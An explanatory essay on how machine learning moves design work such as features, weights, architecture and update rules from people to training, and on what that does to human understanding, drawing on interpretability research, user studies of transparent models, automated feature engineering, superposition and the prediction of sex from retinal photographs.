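# Algorithms that design other algorithms, and what happens to human understanding of them

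## From hand-picked features to machine-picked ones

An algorithm is a set of instructions for completing a task. For most of the history of computing, people wrote all of those instructions themselves. *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell, 2021) reports that programmers in US federal agencies did all the work of modelling reality and also had to build the agency's aims into the code. With machine learning, the computer does part of that work. A person supplies examples and a measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts the program until it does well on that measure.

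The amount of design work that moves from people to training varies. At the least, training only fills in some numbers in a formula that a person has laid out. It can also determine which properties of the data the formula uses, the shape of the formula, or even the training procedure itself. These steps often improve performance, but they also mean that a designer can no longer write down some things about the system before it runs.

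### A lender's scorecard

Imagine a lender who decides on loans with a table of points and a pass mark of 70.

| Feature | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | under £20,000: 10 points | £20,000–£40,000: 25 points | over £40,000: 40 points |
| Years in current job | under 1: 5 points | 1–5: 15 points | over 5: 30 points |
| Missed payments in two years | none: 40 points | one: 20 points | two or more: 0 points |

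An applicant earns £32,000, has held the same job for three years and missed one payment last spring. The total is 25 + 15 + 20 = 60, and the lender refuses the loan. The points also show the reason for the refusal. Without the missed payment the total would have been 80, and with six years in the job it would have been 75, so either change would have been enough. Anyone with the card could have worked this out by hand before the applicant applied. These numbers are invented, but the form is real. Elder Research, a consultancy, gives a card that scores age, income and home ownership, on which a 32-year-old homeowner earning $30,000 gets 525 points against a threshold of 500.

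Income, years in job and missed payments are *features*, measurable properties of the input that a system uses to reach its output. The points are *weights*, numbers that set how much a feature counts. Strictly, each band is a yes-or-no feature with its own weight. For example, an applicant's income either is between £20,000 and £40,000 or isn't, and this feature adds 25 points if it is. A system's *representation* of its input is the whole set of features it encodes that input in before it decides. This card represents a person with three entries, so two applicants with the same three entries get the same answer however much they differ otherwise.

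Somebody at the lender, probably a manager with long experience of bad debts, picked the features, the bands, the points and the pass mark, so no computer has learned anything yet.

### Handing over the weights

A lender with records of past loans can do better than the manager's guess at the points. The usual tool is logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features and squeezes the sum into a probability. With income in tens of thousands of pounds, a half-trained model might look like this:

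z = −0.5 + 0.5 × income + 0.2 × years in job − 1.2 × missed payments

probability of repayment = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For the applicant above, z = −0.5 + 1.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62.

Training needs an *objective*, the quantity to be raised or lowered. Here the objective is the average, over all past loans, of −ln(the probability the model gave to the actual outcome). If the applicant got the loan and repaid it, the forecast of 0.62 adds a penalty of 0.47; a forecast of 0.95 would have added only 0.05. Training also needs an *update rule*, the procedure that changes the weights in response to data. The simplest is gradient descent, which for this model shifts each weight by a small constant times the forecast error times the feature's value. With a constant of 0.1 and an error of 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, the weight on missed payments goes from −1.2 to about −1.16, and the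 weight on years in job from 0.2 to about 0.31. Because a borrower with a missed payment repaid, missed payments now lower the model's forecast slightly less. Training repeats this over thousands of loans until the objective stops falling.

People still do much of the design. MathWorks' *About Credit Scorecards* describes a procedure in which an analyst chooses the candidate features, sorts customers into bands, and measures how well each band separates good customers from bad ones. A band that holds 30% of the good customers and 10% of the bad ones gets ln(30/10), about 1.1. A band with equal shares of both gets zero and doesn't help separate them. A regression then finds which features work best together. The analyst can no longer state in advance how many points a missed payment will subtract or, with awkward data, even whether more time in a job will raise or lower the score. After training,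 though, the analyst can read the answers from a handful of numbers.

That seems to be a large part of why lenders have been slow to hand over more. *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard* says regulated lenders want explanations for each band and constraints that stop a score from moving the wrong way as a feature rises. It also cites a 2022 comparison in which a carefully built scorecard came within one or two per cent of newer, tuned models at ranking good borrowers above bad. It says a 1% gain often doesn't cover the cost of governing the more complicated model.

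### Handing over the features

Three simple features suit a loan form much better than a photograph or a recording, where choosing features used to be most of the work. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) wrote in *Representation Learning* that much of the effort in deploying machine learning went into designing such inputs by hand. They saw this as using human ingenuity to make up for the algorithms' inability to extract useful information from raw data on their own.

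A neural network does some of this feature extraction itself. Between the raw input and the final weighted sum, it inserts layers of intermediate signals, each a weighted sum of the signals before it, passed through a nonlinear function. Without that function, any stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, and the network would be equivalent to the old regression but take more computation. According to *Empirical Evaluation and Theoretical Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022), the nonlinearity lets the network form its own feature vector to suit the objective, so feature engineering becomes a lower priority.

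Suppose the lender trains one, and one of the intermediate signals comes out as

h = max(0, missed payments − 0.5 × years in job)

h is zero for the applicant with one missed payment and three years in the job, so the missed payment does not count on this signal. The same missed payment gives 0.75 for somebody six months into a job. The signal amounts to "missed payments that a steady job does not make up for", a sensible feature that was not on anybody's list.

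This signal happens to have an English name, but a real network has thousands of such signals or more, and they work in combination. Bengio and colleagues give a counting argument for why this is powerful. Ten separate clusters can tell apart ten kinds of input, while ten on-or-off features used together can tell apart up to 2^10, or 1,024. This may also be why a single learned feature need not mean much to a loan officer, since the information is in the pattern across all the features. The lender still chooses the raw data, the objective and the pass mark, but can no longer say beforehand which properties of an applicant will count.

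### Handing over the architecture and the update rule

Somebody still has to choose the network's architecture, which is how many layers it has and what connects to what. For years people did this by experience and trial. A search program can run the trials instead. It proposes designs, trains each one, scores them on data held back from training and keeps the best. The person then only sets the range of designs the program may try and the score it uses to rank them.

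The remaining hand-designed part is the update rule. People derived the formula for gradient descent and typed it in, and Schmidhuber (2026) observes in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* that humans "invented and hardwired" the most widely used learning algorithms in general. *Meta-learning* tries to improve the rule itself by wrapping one training process around another. The *inner loop* learns a task, and the *outer loop* changes how the inner loop learns.

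Suppose the lender works in thirty countries. In each country an inner loop trains a scoring model, step by step:

new weights = old weights + U(error signals; φ)

Here U is an update rule with its own adjustable numbers φ. The outer loop measures how well all thirty models turned out and changes φ to improve the next round. Schmidhuber would not call this meta-learning, a term he reserves for systems that can rewrite their own learning code in any computable way. He distinguishes true meta-learning from both tuning a few settings and transfer learning, in which a network trained on one set of images learns another set faster.

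Even in the modest version, the lender loses a guarantee. With gradient descent, an analyst knows before seeing any data that a repaid loan from someone with a missed payment will reduce the regression's penalty for missed payments, because the formula ensures it. With a learned U, the analyst can't be sure of this unless somebody builds the guarantee in.

The table adds up the handovers, so that each row includes those above it.

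| Choice handed over | By what means | What a person still decides | What the person can no longer state in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hand-built scorecard | Features, bands, points, pass mark | Nothing |
| Weights | Logistic regression | Features, bands, objective, update rule | What a missed payment costs |
| Features | Neural network | Raw data, architecture, objective, update rule | Which properties of an applicant count |
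| Architecture | Automated search over designs | Range of designs, objective, update rule | How many layers there are and how they connect |
| Update rule | Meta-learning | Training tasks, outer objective, the outer loop's own rule | How one more repaid loan will change the model |

The data, the starting point and any random choices made along the way determine the result of training, so a person could always get it by running the procedure. But there is no longer any way to know the result in advance, meaning without running the procedure.

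### From 1987 to 2026

The idea in the last row of the table is one of the older ones in the field. In a diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), Schmidhuber argued that no small set of algorithms could capture learning, and that a system should therefore learn its learning methods too. While working on any problem, it should also try to improve the strategies it uses to solve that problem. Schmidhuber wanted further levels as well, with the system improving how it improves those strategies. Schmidhuber reported that the experiments showed no concrete case of a system reworking itself in this way, and that the computers of the day were clearly too weak to make one likely. By Schmidhuber's later estimate, computing then cost roughly a hundred million times what it does now.

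The choice of features passed from people to machines much more visibly. From 2010, every team in the ImageNet challenge trained its system on the same set of about 1.2 million photographs, then used it to sort unseen ones into 1,000 categories, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the right label was missing from a system's five best guesses. The organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), records what the winners used. In 2010 a team from NEC won with an error of 28.2%, building on SIFT, a hand-designed method that picks out distinctive points in an image and describes the surroundings of each. Two years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network with 60 million adjustable numbers that took in only the colour values of the pixels. Its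 error was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed image descriptors.

The field switched to deep learning almost at once. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the contest had no deep-learning entries in its first two years and one in 2012, but that nearly all entries used deep learning by 2014. By 2017 the winning entry had an error rate of 2.25%, compared with about 5% for a trained person.

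The contest did not isolate the effect of learned features, so they can't be credited with the whole ten-point gap. The 2012 network was also unusually large, ran on graphics processors and used a new training trick. A comparison from speech recognition is somewhat tighter. Bengio and colleagues report that a Microsoft system's word error rate on one benchmark fell from 27.4% to 18.5% when a deep network replaced the older statistical model. Both were trained on the same 309 hours of speech.

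People still made design choices, but they now chose network architectures instead of features. The 2013 ImageNet winner picked its architectures with the help of pictures of what earlier networks responded to, and the 2014 winners based theirs partly on an intuition about how brain cells wire together. By 2017 software was taking over some of this work too, and Xconomy, a technology news site, pointed to several recent cases of machine-learning software that made machine-learning software.

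Xconomy was reacting to a line in *Code-Dependent*, a report published that year by the Pew Research Center with Elon University. Rainie and Anderson wrote in its introduction that perhaps "in the future algorithms will write many if not most algorithms". The line was not based on a survey result. The 1,302 respondents answered a different question, whether the overall effect of algorithms would be good or bad, and they split almost evenly (38% mostly good, 37% mostly bad). Pew made clear that they were not a random sample. Still, several of them discussed the prospect or something close to it. Rebecca MacKinnon, who ran a digital-rights project, said that algorithms driven by machine learning quickly become opaque "even to their creators". Jonathan Grudin of Microsoft was calmer, saying that people create the algorithms and adjust them.

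The remark can be read in two ways. If a trained network counts as an algorithm written by another algorithm, the remark was already true of a great many systems in 2017. If it refers to source code, it had come true by 2026 inside at least one leading AI company and was about halfway to coming true across the programming profession. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), about 15,000 developers estimated on average that AI agents had written about 47% of their code outright.

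## What makes a system legible to people

Anyone who knows the programming language can read code that an AI agent has written, but they may not know why it works or what it will do with a strange input. A system is *readable* if a person can follow its code or formula line by line. It is *legible* if a suitably trained person can predict and explain its behaviour, which is a stricter standard. People usually also want to know when a system will fail, and they may not know this even about a system they can explain.

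### Reading, predicting, explaining and foreseeing failure

Being able to read a system doesn't guarantee being able to predict it. A standard way to generate random-looking numbers is to multiply the previous number by 16,807, divide by 2,147,483,647 and keep the remainder. Starting from 1, this gives 16,807, then 282,475,249, then 1,622,650,073. A schoolchild could follow these steps, but nobody can tell whether the fiftieth number will be odd or even without doing the arithmetic.

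People can also predict what a system will do without being able to explain why it works. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) gives the example of Ray Fair's 1978 model of American elections, in which a strong economy outweighs the other causes and keeps the incumbent party in power. Anyone who reads the economic news can guess the model's forecast, and the correlation between the economy and election results has held up fairly well. Political scientists still wanted to know what process produces the correlation, since the model doesn't include one.

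Cosmologists have been able to explain why a calculation ought to work without knowing where their software would go wrong. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, who knew the theory behind a model, ran it through two standard software packages. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that nobody in the field had known about.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

A system can be hard to understand for reasons that have little to do with the system itself. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scores: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the observer's lack of technical skill, and the way machine learning works at the scale where it is useful. Training adjusts a very large number of quantities together to improve a score, whereas people reason with a few named concepts.

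Publishing how a system works solves the problem of secrecy. If the lender from the previous section publishes its scorecard, any applicant can work out a score. An applicant who can't read code can learn to, or ask somebody who can. But neither disclosure nor skill helps much when a system is too large for a person to follow. The designers of the 2012 ImageNet winner could not have read through its 60 million numbers and explained why it labeled a particular photograph a leopard.

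Disclosure is useful because outside experts can't study a system they can't access. But Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, point out that people sometimes assume that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. A lender could publish every weight in a large network, and applicants would be about as well informed as before.

### What counts as transparent

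Creel sets secrecy and lack of skill aside and asks what is opaque even to skilled people with full access. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had worked on much the same problem, and complained that researchers kept calling models "interpretable" without saying what they meant. Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the input and the model's numbers and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation to the output.
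- *Decomposability*: each input, number and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

No type of model is inherently legible. Lipton argues that a big enough linear model or a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a readable weight can be misleading. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

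Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about a program. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this. Creel holds that a person can have any one of the three without the others. Genetic programming, which creates programs by mutating and recombining the best performers, can produce code that people can inspect in full but whose overall algorithm remains obscure.

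Creel also objects to simulatability as a test. Following one input through to its output shows little about the rest of the system, because that input might have taken the easiest route, such as one that immediately produces an error message. Following every route isn't practical either, because the possible inputs are unlimited. Creel argues that a person needs to grasp how the parts fit together. Lipton's wording leaves open whether following one route is enough, so the objection may apply only to the weaker reading, on which it is.

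Lipton and Creel differ more clearly over *post-hoc explanation*, in which a separate method describes decisions a model has already made. One such method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs around a single case. For a flu diagnosis, it might list "sneeze, headache, no fatigue". Lipton distinguishes post-hoc explanation from transparency because it often doesn't show how the model works, and warns that people could optimise explanations to be plausible and soothing. Creel counts a list like LIME's as partial functional transparency because it identifies what mattered in that one decision, even though the original system never used such a list.

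Creel's partial credit seems fair as long as the explanation is accurate. An inaccurate explanation may leave the person worse off than no explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that an incorrect explanation can give people a coherent understanding of the wrong feature.

### Three awkward systems

Suppose the lender buys 10,000 measurements of each applicant, labelled only x1 to x10,000, and trains a weighted sum on them. At ten seconds per multiplication, one score would take about 28 hours to work out by hand, so the model isn't simulatable. It isn't decomposable either, because nobody can say what x4,812 measures or whether its weight is sensible. It can still be algorithmically transparent, since with enough data the training has a single best solution. On Creel's account, people can understand the algorithm and the code but lack knowledge of the data.

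Some of this opacity may be fixable. If the data seller removed the names, disclosing them would let an analyst spot a suspicious weight, though the review would still take 28 hours. Even without the names, raising x4,812 by one always changes the sum by the same amount, whatever the other 9,999 values are, which is usually not true of a neural network.

Suppose a network reads applicants' bank statements and produces two signals, A and B, and the lender puts a short decision tree on top. The tree's rule is to refuse the loan if A is above 0.7 and B is below 0.2, and otherwise to lend. A clerk can apply this rule in seconds if given A and B, but can't work out those signals from the bank statements. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still uses Lipton's three categories, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. That wouldn't help here, because this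 tree is already about as shallow as a tree can be.

The tree is simulatable but not decomposable under Lipton's definitions. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) rules out that combination, because it treats every simulatable model as decomposable and requires a decomposable model's inputs to be readily interpretable. The survey's stricter version seems more useful here, because a lender who advertised the tree as a transparent model would be misleading people. If A turned out to mean "missed payments that a steady job does not make up for", like the signal in the previous section, most of the problem would go away.

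The last system is a one-line rule that refuses anyone whose stated income is an exact multiple of £1,000. Suppose a search program found this rule, and it predicts bad debts well on past loans. The rule is simulatable and decomposable, and both the algorithm and the code are obvious, but nobody knows why it works. Perhaps people who invent an income choose round numbers, in which case the rule will stop working once applicants hear about it. Or perhaps one branch with risky customers rounded incomes on its forms, and the rule will stop working when that branch stops rounding. Nobody can tell which explanation is right by reading the rule more carefully.

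A system can pass nearly every test of transparency and still not be legible. Creel calls Fair's election model opaque because it lacks a causal account, although the model seems to meet Creel's own definition of functional transparency. The problem also arises with short bin-packing rules found by automated search.

Lipton cites a case from Caruana and colleagues in which a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real in the data, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, it would have treated patients with asthma less aggressively, and their risk would have risen. To foresee this, the hospital would have needed to know both that the model used the pattern and why the pattern existed.

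### What people do with a model they can see

Definitions can't settle whether showing people a model helps them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people, none of them chosen for any expertise. The participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. Everyone in the main groups saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same rounded predictions. The groups differed in whether the model used two of those facts or all eight, and in whether people could see its formula. The two-feature formula was:

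price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first two experiments, people guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve flats, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two flats were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model's prediction for it was $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the prediction would have been $816,000. The researchers invented this flat because the model does not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms and so was bound to price it too high.

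| Experiment | People | What was different | Predicting the model | Following it on ordinary flats | Correcting it on the three-bathroom flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Best with the two-feature formula visible | No significant difference | Worse with a visible formula |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Best with the two-feature formula visible | No significant difference | Worse with a visible formula |
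| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate first | – | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about odd flats | – | – | Worse with a visible formula, unless people saw the warning |

(A dash means that the experiment did not test this. "Following" compares the visible two-feature model with the hidden eight-feature one.)

Seeing the simple formula helped people predict the model's output, but seeing the eight-feature formula did not. The group shown the eight-feature formula made the largest errors of the four groups, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. On ordinary flats, people would have done better on average by copying the model than by adjusting its predictions. People who could see the simple formula departed from their model's predictions about as much as those given the eight-feature black box.

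Surprisingly, people who could see the formula were less likely to correct the model's mistake, and stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom flat. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers distracted them from how strange the flat was, and that having just worked out the model's high price may also have raised their own estimates. The later experiments fit this explanation fairly well. The disadvantage disappeared when people priced the flats before they were shown the model, and also when a message told them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

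This was one simple model and one task, and data scientists might have behaved differently. The researchers found the model's weak spot by looking at the large weight on bathrooms, which would have been much harder with a black box. A visible formula seems to help people looking for faults more than people working through a list of flats.

A newer experiment also found little benefit for ordinary users. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people forecast hourly bike rentals. Some of them saw graphs of how each of six features, such as temperature and time of day, affected the model's forecast. Among those who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9% used it with the graphs and 60.2% without. The average error was 109 bikes with the graphs and 116 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study was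 too small to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 1,289 people to detect an effect of that size reliably. Letting people adjust the forecast by up to 50 bikes made a clearer difference, raising the share who used the model from 51.1% to 73.9%.

People can also learn to predict a system without seeing inside it. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people political posts in an order set by one of 25 ranking algorithms. After some practice with feedback, each person predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. People were right 85% of the time when the algorithm ranked posts by a single concept that came readily to mind and scored posts on it much as they would. When any of those conditions failed, they were right 54% of the time, compared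 with 50% for guessing.

Complexity had surprisingly little effect on how predictable an algorithm was. The predictable group included rankings by writing quality, as scored by the large language model GPT-4o, while the unpredictable group included a simple count of first-person pronouns. The researchers sorted the algorithms into these groups by judgement, and some of the failing ones were contrived, so the gap may be smaller among real products. But the result suggests that machine-picked features will be hard to predict mainly when they match no concept people already have.

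### Legible to whom, and for what

Those concepts vary from person to person. Popowski and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates American crows from common ravens. An ornithologist could probably predict its output, but most other people could not. Legibility also depends on what the person needs to do. Creel observes that a step-by-step record of a diagnostic network would be useless to a doctor, who wants to know which symptoms counted, but could help the people who maintain the system find certain faults.

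The same goes for the lender. Its developer needs to know which kinds of applicant the model will misjudge, and can spend weeks studying the weights and test data. A regulator may want to know whether the model treats some group unfairly, and the code may not show it. Creel's example is the scores that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. These scores often rely on past arrests, and where police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, bias in the data will bias the scores. The regulator therefore has to know how the data were collected, which is a matter of run transparency.

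A refused applicant has much less time and usually cares about only one case. They could see from the scorecard that the missed payment made the difference, and then check whether it happened. Lipton argues that an explanation helps someone contest a decision only if its claims could turn out to be false and the decision can be changed when they do. A full list of a network's weights would give the applicant nothing to dispute, whatever the law requires the lender to explain.

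## Features that machines find for themselves

An applicant refused credit can dispute a missed payment because somebody decided that missed payments would count. *Automated feature discovery* is any process in which a machine generates and selects the features instead of a person, and people can't always name the features it produces. Some programs combine the columns of a table using a fixed set of operations, so each feature comes with a formula showing how it was made. Neural networks form features in their hidden layers, which are layers of intermediate signals, and provide no such formula.

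### Combining the columns of a table

A lender usually keeps separate, linked tables of applicants, their past loans, and every payment on those loans. A scoring model needs a single row per applicant, so somebody has to summarize hundreds of payments in a few numbers. Kanter and Veeramachaneni (2015), in *Deep Feature Synthesis*, automated this step with a method that follows the links between tables and applies operations such as count, sum, mean and maximum at each link.

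Suppose an applicant has had two loans. The payments on one were 0, 3 and 12 days late, and those on the other were 0, 0 and 4 days late.

1. For each loan, the program takes the maximum number of days late, which gives 12 and 4.
2. It takes the mean of those two numbers, 8, and stores it in the applicant's row.
3. It labels the new column with the operations that made it: MEAN(loans.MAX(payments.days_late)).
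4. It does the same for other columns and other operations, then keeps the features that best predict repayment.

"Deep" refers to this stacking of operations, not to deep neural networks. The feature measures how late this person's worst payment on a loan tends to be. A loan officer might well have thought of it, but would not have had time to think of all the others. Ten columns of payment data and five operations at each of two links give 10 × 5 × 5 = 250 features, and a third link would make it 1,250.

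Most of these features are useless, but some look useful by luck. If a program tested 40,000 useless features and each had a 5% chance of passing, about 2,000 would pass. The program therefore has to check its choices on records it did not use to make them.

Robohub's *ML 2.0* (2018) describes how the consultancy Accenture used Featuretools, an open-source version of the method, to predict which software projects would run into trouble. Featuretools proposed 40,000 features, and Accenture's experts could narrow them to the 100 most promising because each had a description they could read. The resulting model correctly predicted more than 80% of project outcomes and later made weekly predictions for hundreds of projects. That accuracy is hard to judge without a baseline, since if 80% of projects went well anyway, always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

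A program that applies fixed operations ignores what a column means, so it will average postcodes as well as incomes. A large language model can also use the column names and a description of the task, and might suggest dividing debt by income because lenders often do. Lim and Yoon (2025), in *Multi-level Diagnosis and Evaluation for Robust Tabular Feature Engineering*, found that good features from language models improved predictions by up to 10.52% when there were only a few labelled examples to learn from. The language models' reliability varied a lot between datasets.

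Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024) reported in *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data* that language models favour simple operations, such as adding two columns, over more complex ones, such as grouping rows and averaging within each group. No method is clearly the best yet. *TabDAG* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for features. This search and a variant of it had the best average rank in the paper's tests, but the order of the individual methods remained uncertain.

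People can still help with the selection. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning* (Li, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes operations, and a separate procedure estimates how useful each will be. These estimates are poor in the early rounds, so the system sometimes prompts an expert to judge which of two operations looks more promising. The method improved predictions on various datasets and reduced users' mental effort.

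### How gradient descent makes a feature

A neural network develops its features through many small corrections to its weights, not by trying operations from a list. A very small network is enough to show this.

Suppose a lender records whether each applicant has missed a payment (m) and whether they have a steady job (s). In its past data, people who had missed a payment and had no steady job defaulted, and everyone else repaid. A plain weighted sum of m and s cannot reproduce this pattern. If the four combinations are equally common, the best fit by squared error assigns a risk of 0.75 to the defaulters, 0.25 to two of the groups that repaid, and −0.25 to the third.

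Now let the forecast risk come from one hidden unit:

h = max(0, a × m + b × s)

The objective is half the squared error, added up over the four kinds of applicant. Gradient descent changes the weights as it did in the logistic regression, but skips any kind of applicant for whom h is zero. With a constant of 0.5 and starting weights of a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, training goes like this:

| Round | a | b | Missed payment, no steady job (should be 1) | Missed payment, steady job (should be 0) | Steady job only (should be 0) |
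|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.65 | −0.45 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Eventually | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(Applicants with neither a missed payment nor a steady job get 0 throughout.)

In the first round, the forecast is 0.6 too low for the defaulters and 0.6 too high for people with a missed payment and a steady job. These errors cancel out in the update to a, so only b changes. After that, a rises and b falls until the unit computes max(0, m − s), or "a missed payment without a steady job". This feature formed because it was the way to remove the errors, although nobody had specified it.

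The same process can produce a much worse feature. Suppose one branch scans paper forms, and by coincidence the past applicants who used it are exactly those who defaulted. The lender adds a third fact, p, for whether the form was scanned, with a starting weight of zero. Training now ends with weights of about 0.43 on m, −0.43 on s and 0.57 on p. The forecasts for past applicants are still perfect, and the objective measures nothing else. But if the branch stops using paper, an applicant with a missed payment and no steady job gets a risk of 0.43 instead of 1.

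### Several features in one unit

In a real network, a unit often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature across several units.

Suppose a layer has two units but the task needs three features, A, B and C. The layer can encode A as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each signal by the matching number in that feature's pair, adds the two products and replaces a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the readings are correct: 1 for A and 0 for the others. If A and B are both present, the signals add up to (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read about 0.5 instead of 1. So the scheme works well as long as the features rarely appear together.

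Elhage and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce this arrangement. They trained small networks to compress five features into two units. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

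This makes a single unit hard to interpret. In the three-feature example, the first unit's signal is −0.5 for either B or C, so an analyst watching only that unit could not tell B from C. Researchers have developed tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate these mixtures, but even a cleanly separated feature may not match anything people have a word for.

### Sex from a photograph of the retina

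Ophthalmologists had no known way to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks at Google on about 1.8 million such photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks learned to predict facts from the patients' records, including age, blood pressure, smoking and sex.

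The usual measure of success for a yes-or-no trait is the *AUC*. For sex, this is the probability that a network gives a higher "male" score to a randomly chosen man's photograph than to a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect network scores 1. The networks scored 0.97 both on 12,026 new patients from UK Biobank, a British health study, and on 999 from EyePACS, an American eye-screening service.

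The researchers made heatmaps of the areas that mattered for each of the networks' predictions. Three ophthalmologists marked the anatomy that the heatmaps highlighted, without knowing which prediction each heatmap was for. For sex, they marked the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, on 78 of 100 heatmaps, and blood vessels on 71. This roughly locates the signal but doesn't identify it, since a disc can vary in size, shape, colour and sharpness. The heatmaps also came from separate, smaller networks, so the stronger networks may have used something else.

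Other ophthalmologists offered guesses, from the thickness of the layer behind the retina to traces of mascara. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) tested several ideas with a network they had trained, which identified sex correctly 82.9% of the time. One idea was that women's retinas might have a patchy pattern, because each of a woman's cells randomly switches off one of its two X chromosomes. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they would lack the patches, and a network that relied on patches should mistake them for men. The network classified 33 of 36 as female, so the researchers rejected the idea.

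They also covered parts of 120 photographs with grey squares to see when the network's answer changed. The area around the optic disc mattered in 80% of the photographs. They then looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and noticed that the angle between certain blood vessels differed between the sexes. People could learn to use this angle, but not very well. In an online quiz with a tutorial and 50 practice images, 210 people averaged 54%, though the best scored around 70%.

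Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues took a more systematic approach in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes, then studied its heatmaps and photographs they had altered so that the network rated them as more male or more female. From these they identified 14 possible differences between the sexes, such as longer blood vessels in men. Nine of the 14 were significant in 100 new photographs, and five of those nine were significant again in another 400.

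The second check turned out to matter a great deal. The table gives the size of some of the differences, in standard deviations.

| Difference between men and women | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Size of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Share of the retina covered by vessels | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
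| Darkness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

The difference in disc size did not replicate, even though it had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising by luck in the first set. Delavari and colleagues criticise an earlier study by Yamashita and colleagues for testing about 40 measurements on one dataset without allowing for the number of tests. That study did show that named features carry a fair amount of information. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* recounts that a combination of measurements such as vessel angles, disc shape and colour reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults.

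Delavari and colleagues also tried to teach people the new markers. They asked 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images to pick out the man's photograph from a pair. Before training, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, neither significantly better than chance. After a lesson and practice lasting about 15 minutes in total, they scored 65.9% and 66.2%. The practice included feedback, and no group practised without the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from practice rather than from learning the markers.

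AUC also measures success at picking the man from a pair, so the scores are roughly comparable. The trained people did about as well as the researchers' own network, which was trained on only 3,306 photographs and scored 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets. Their scores were still far below the 0.97 that Poplin and colleagues reported, although that was on different photographs. So people can now name part of the signal, but probably not most of it.

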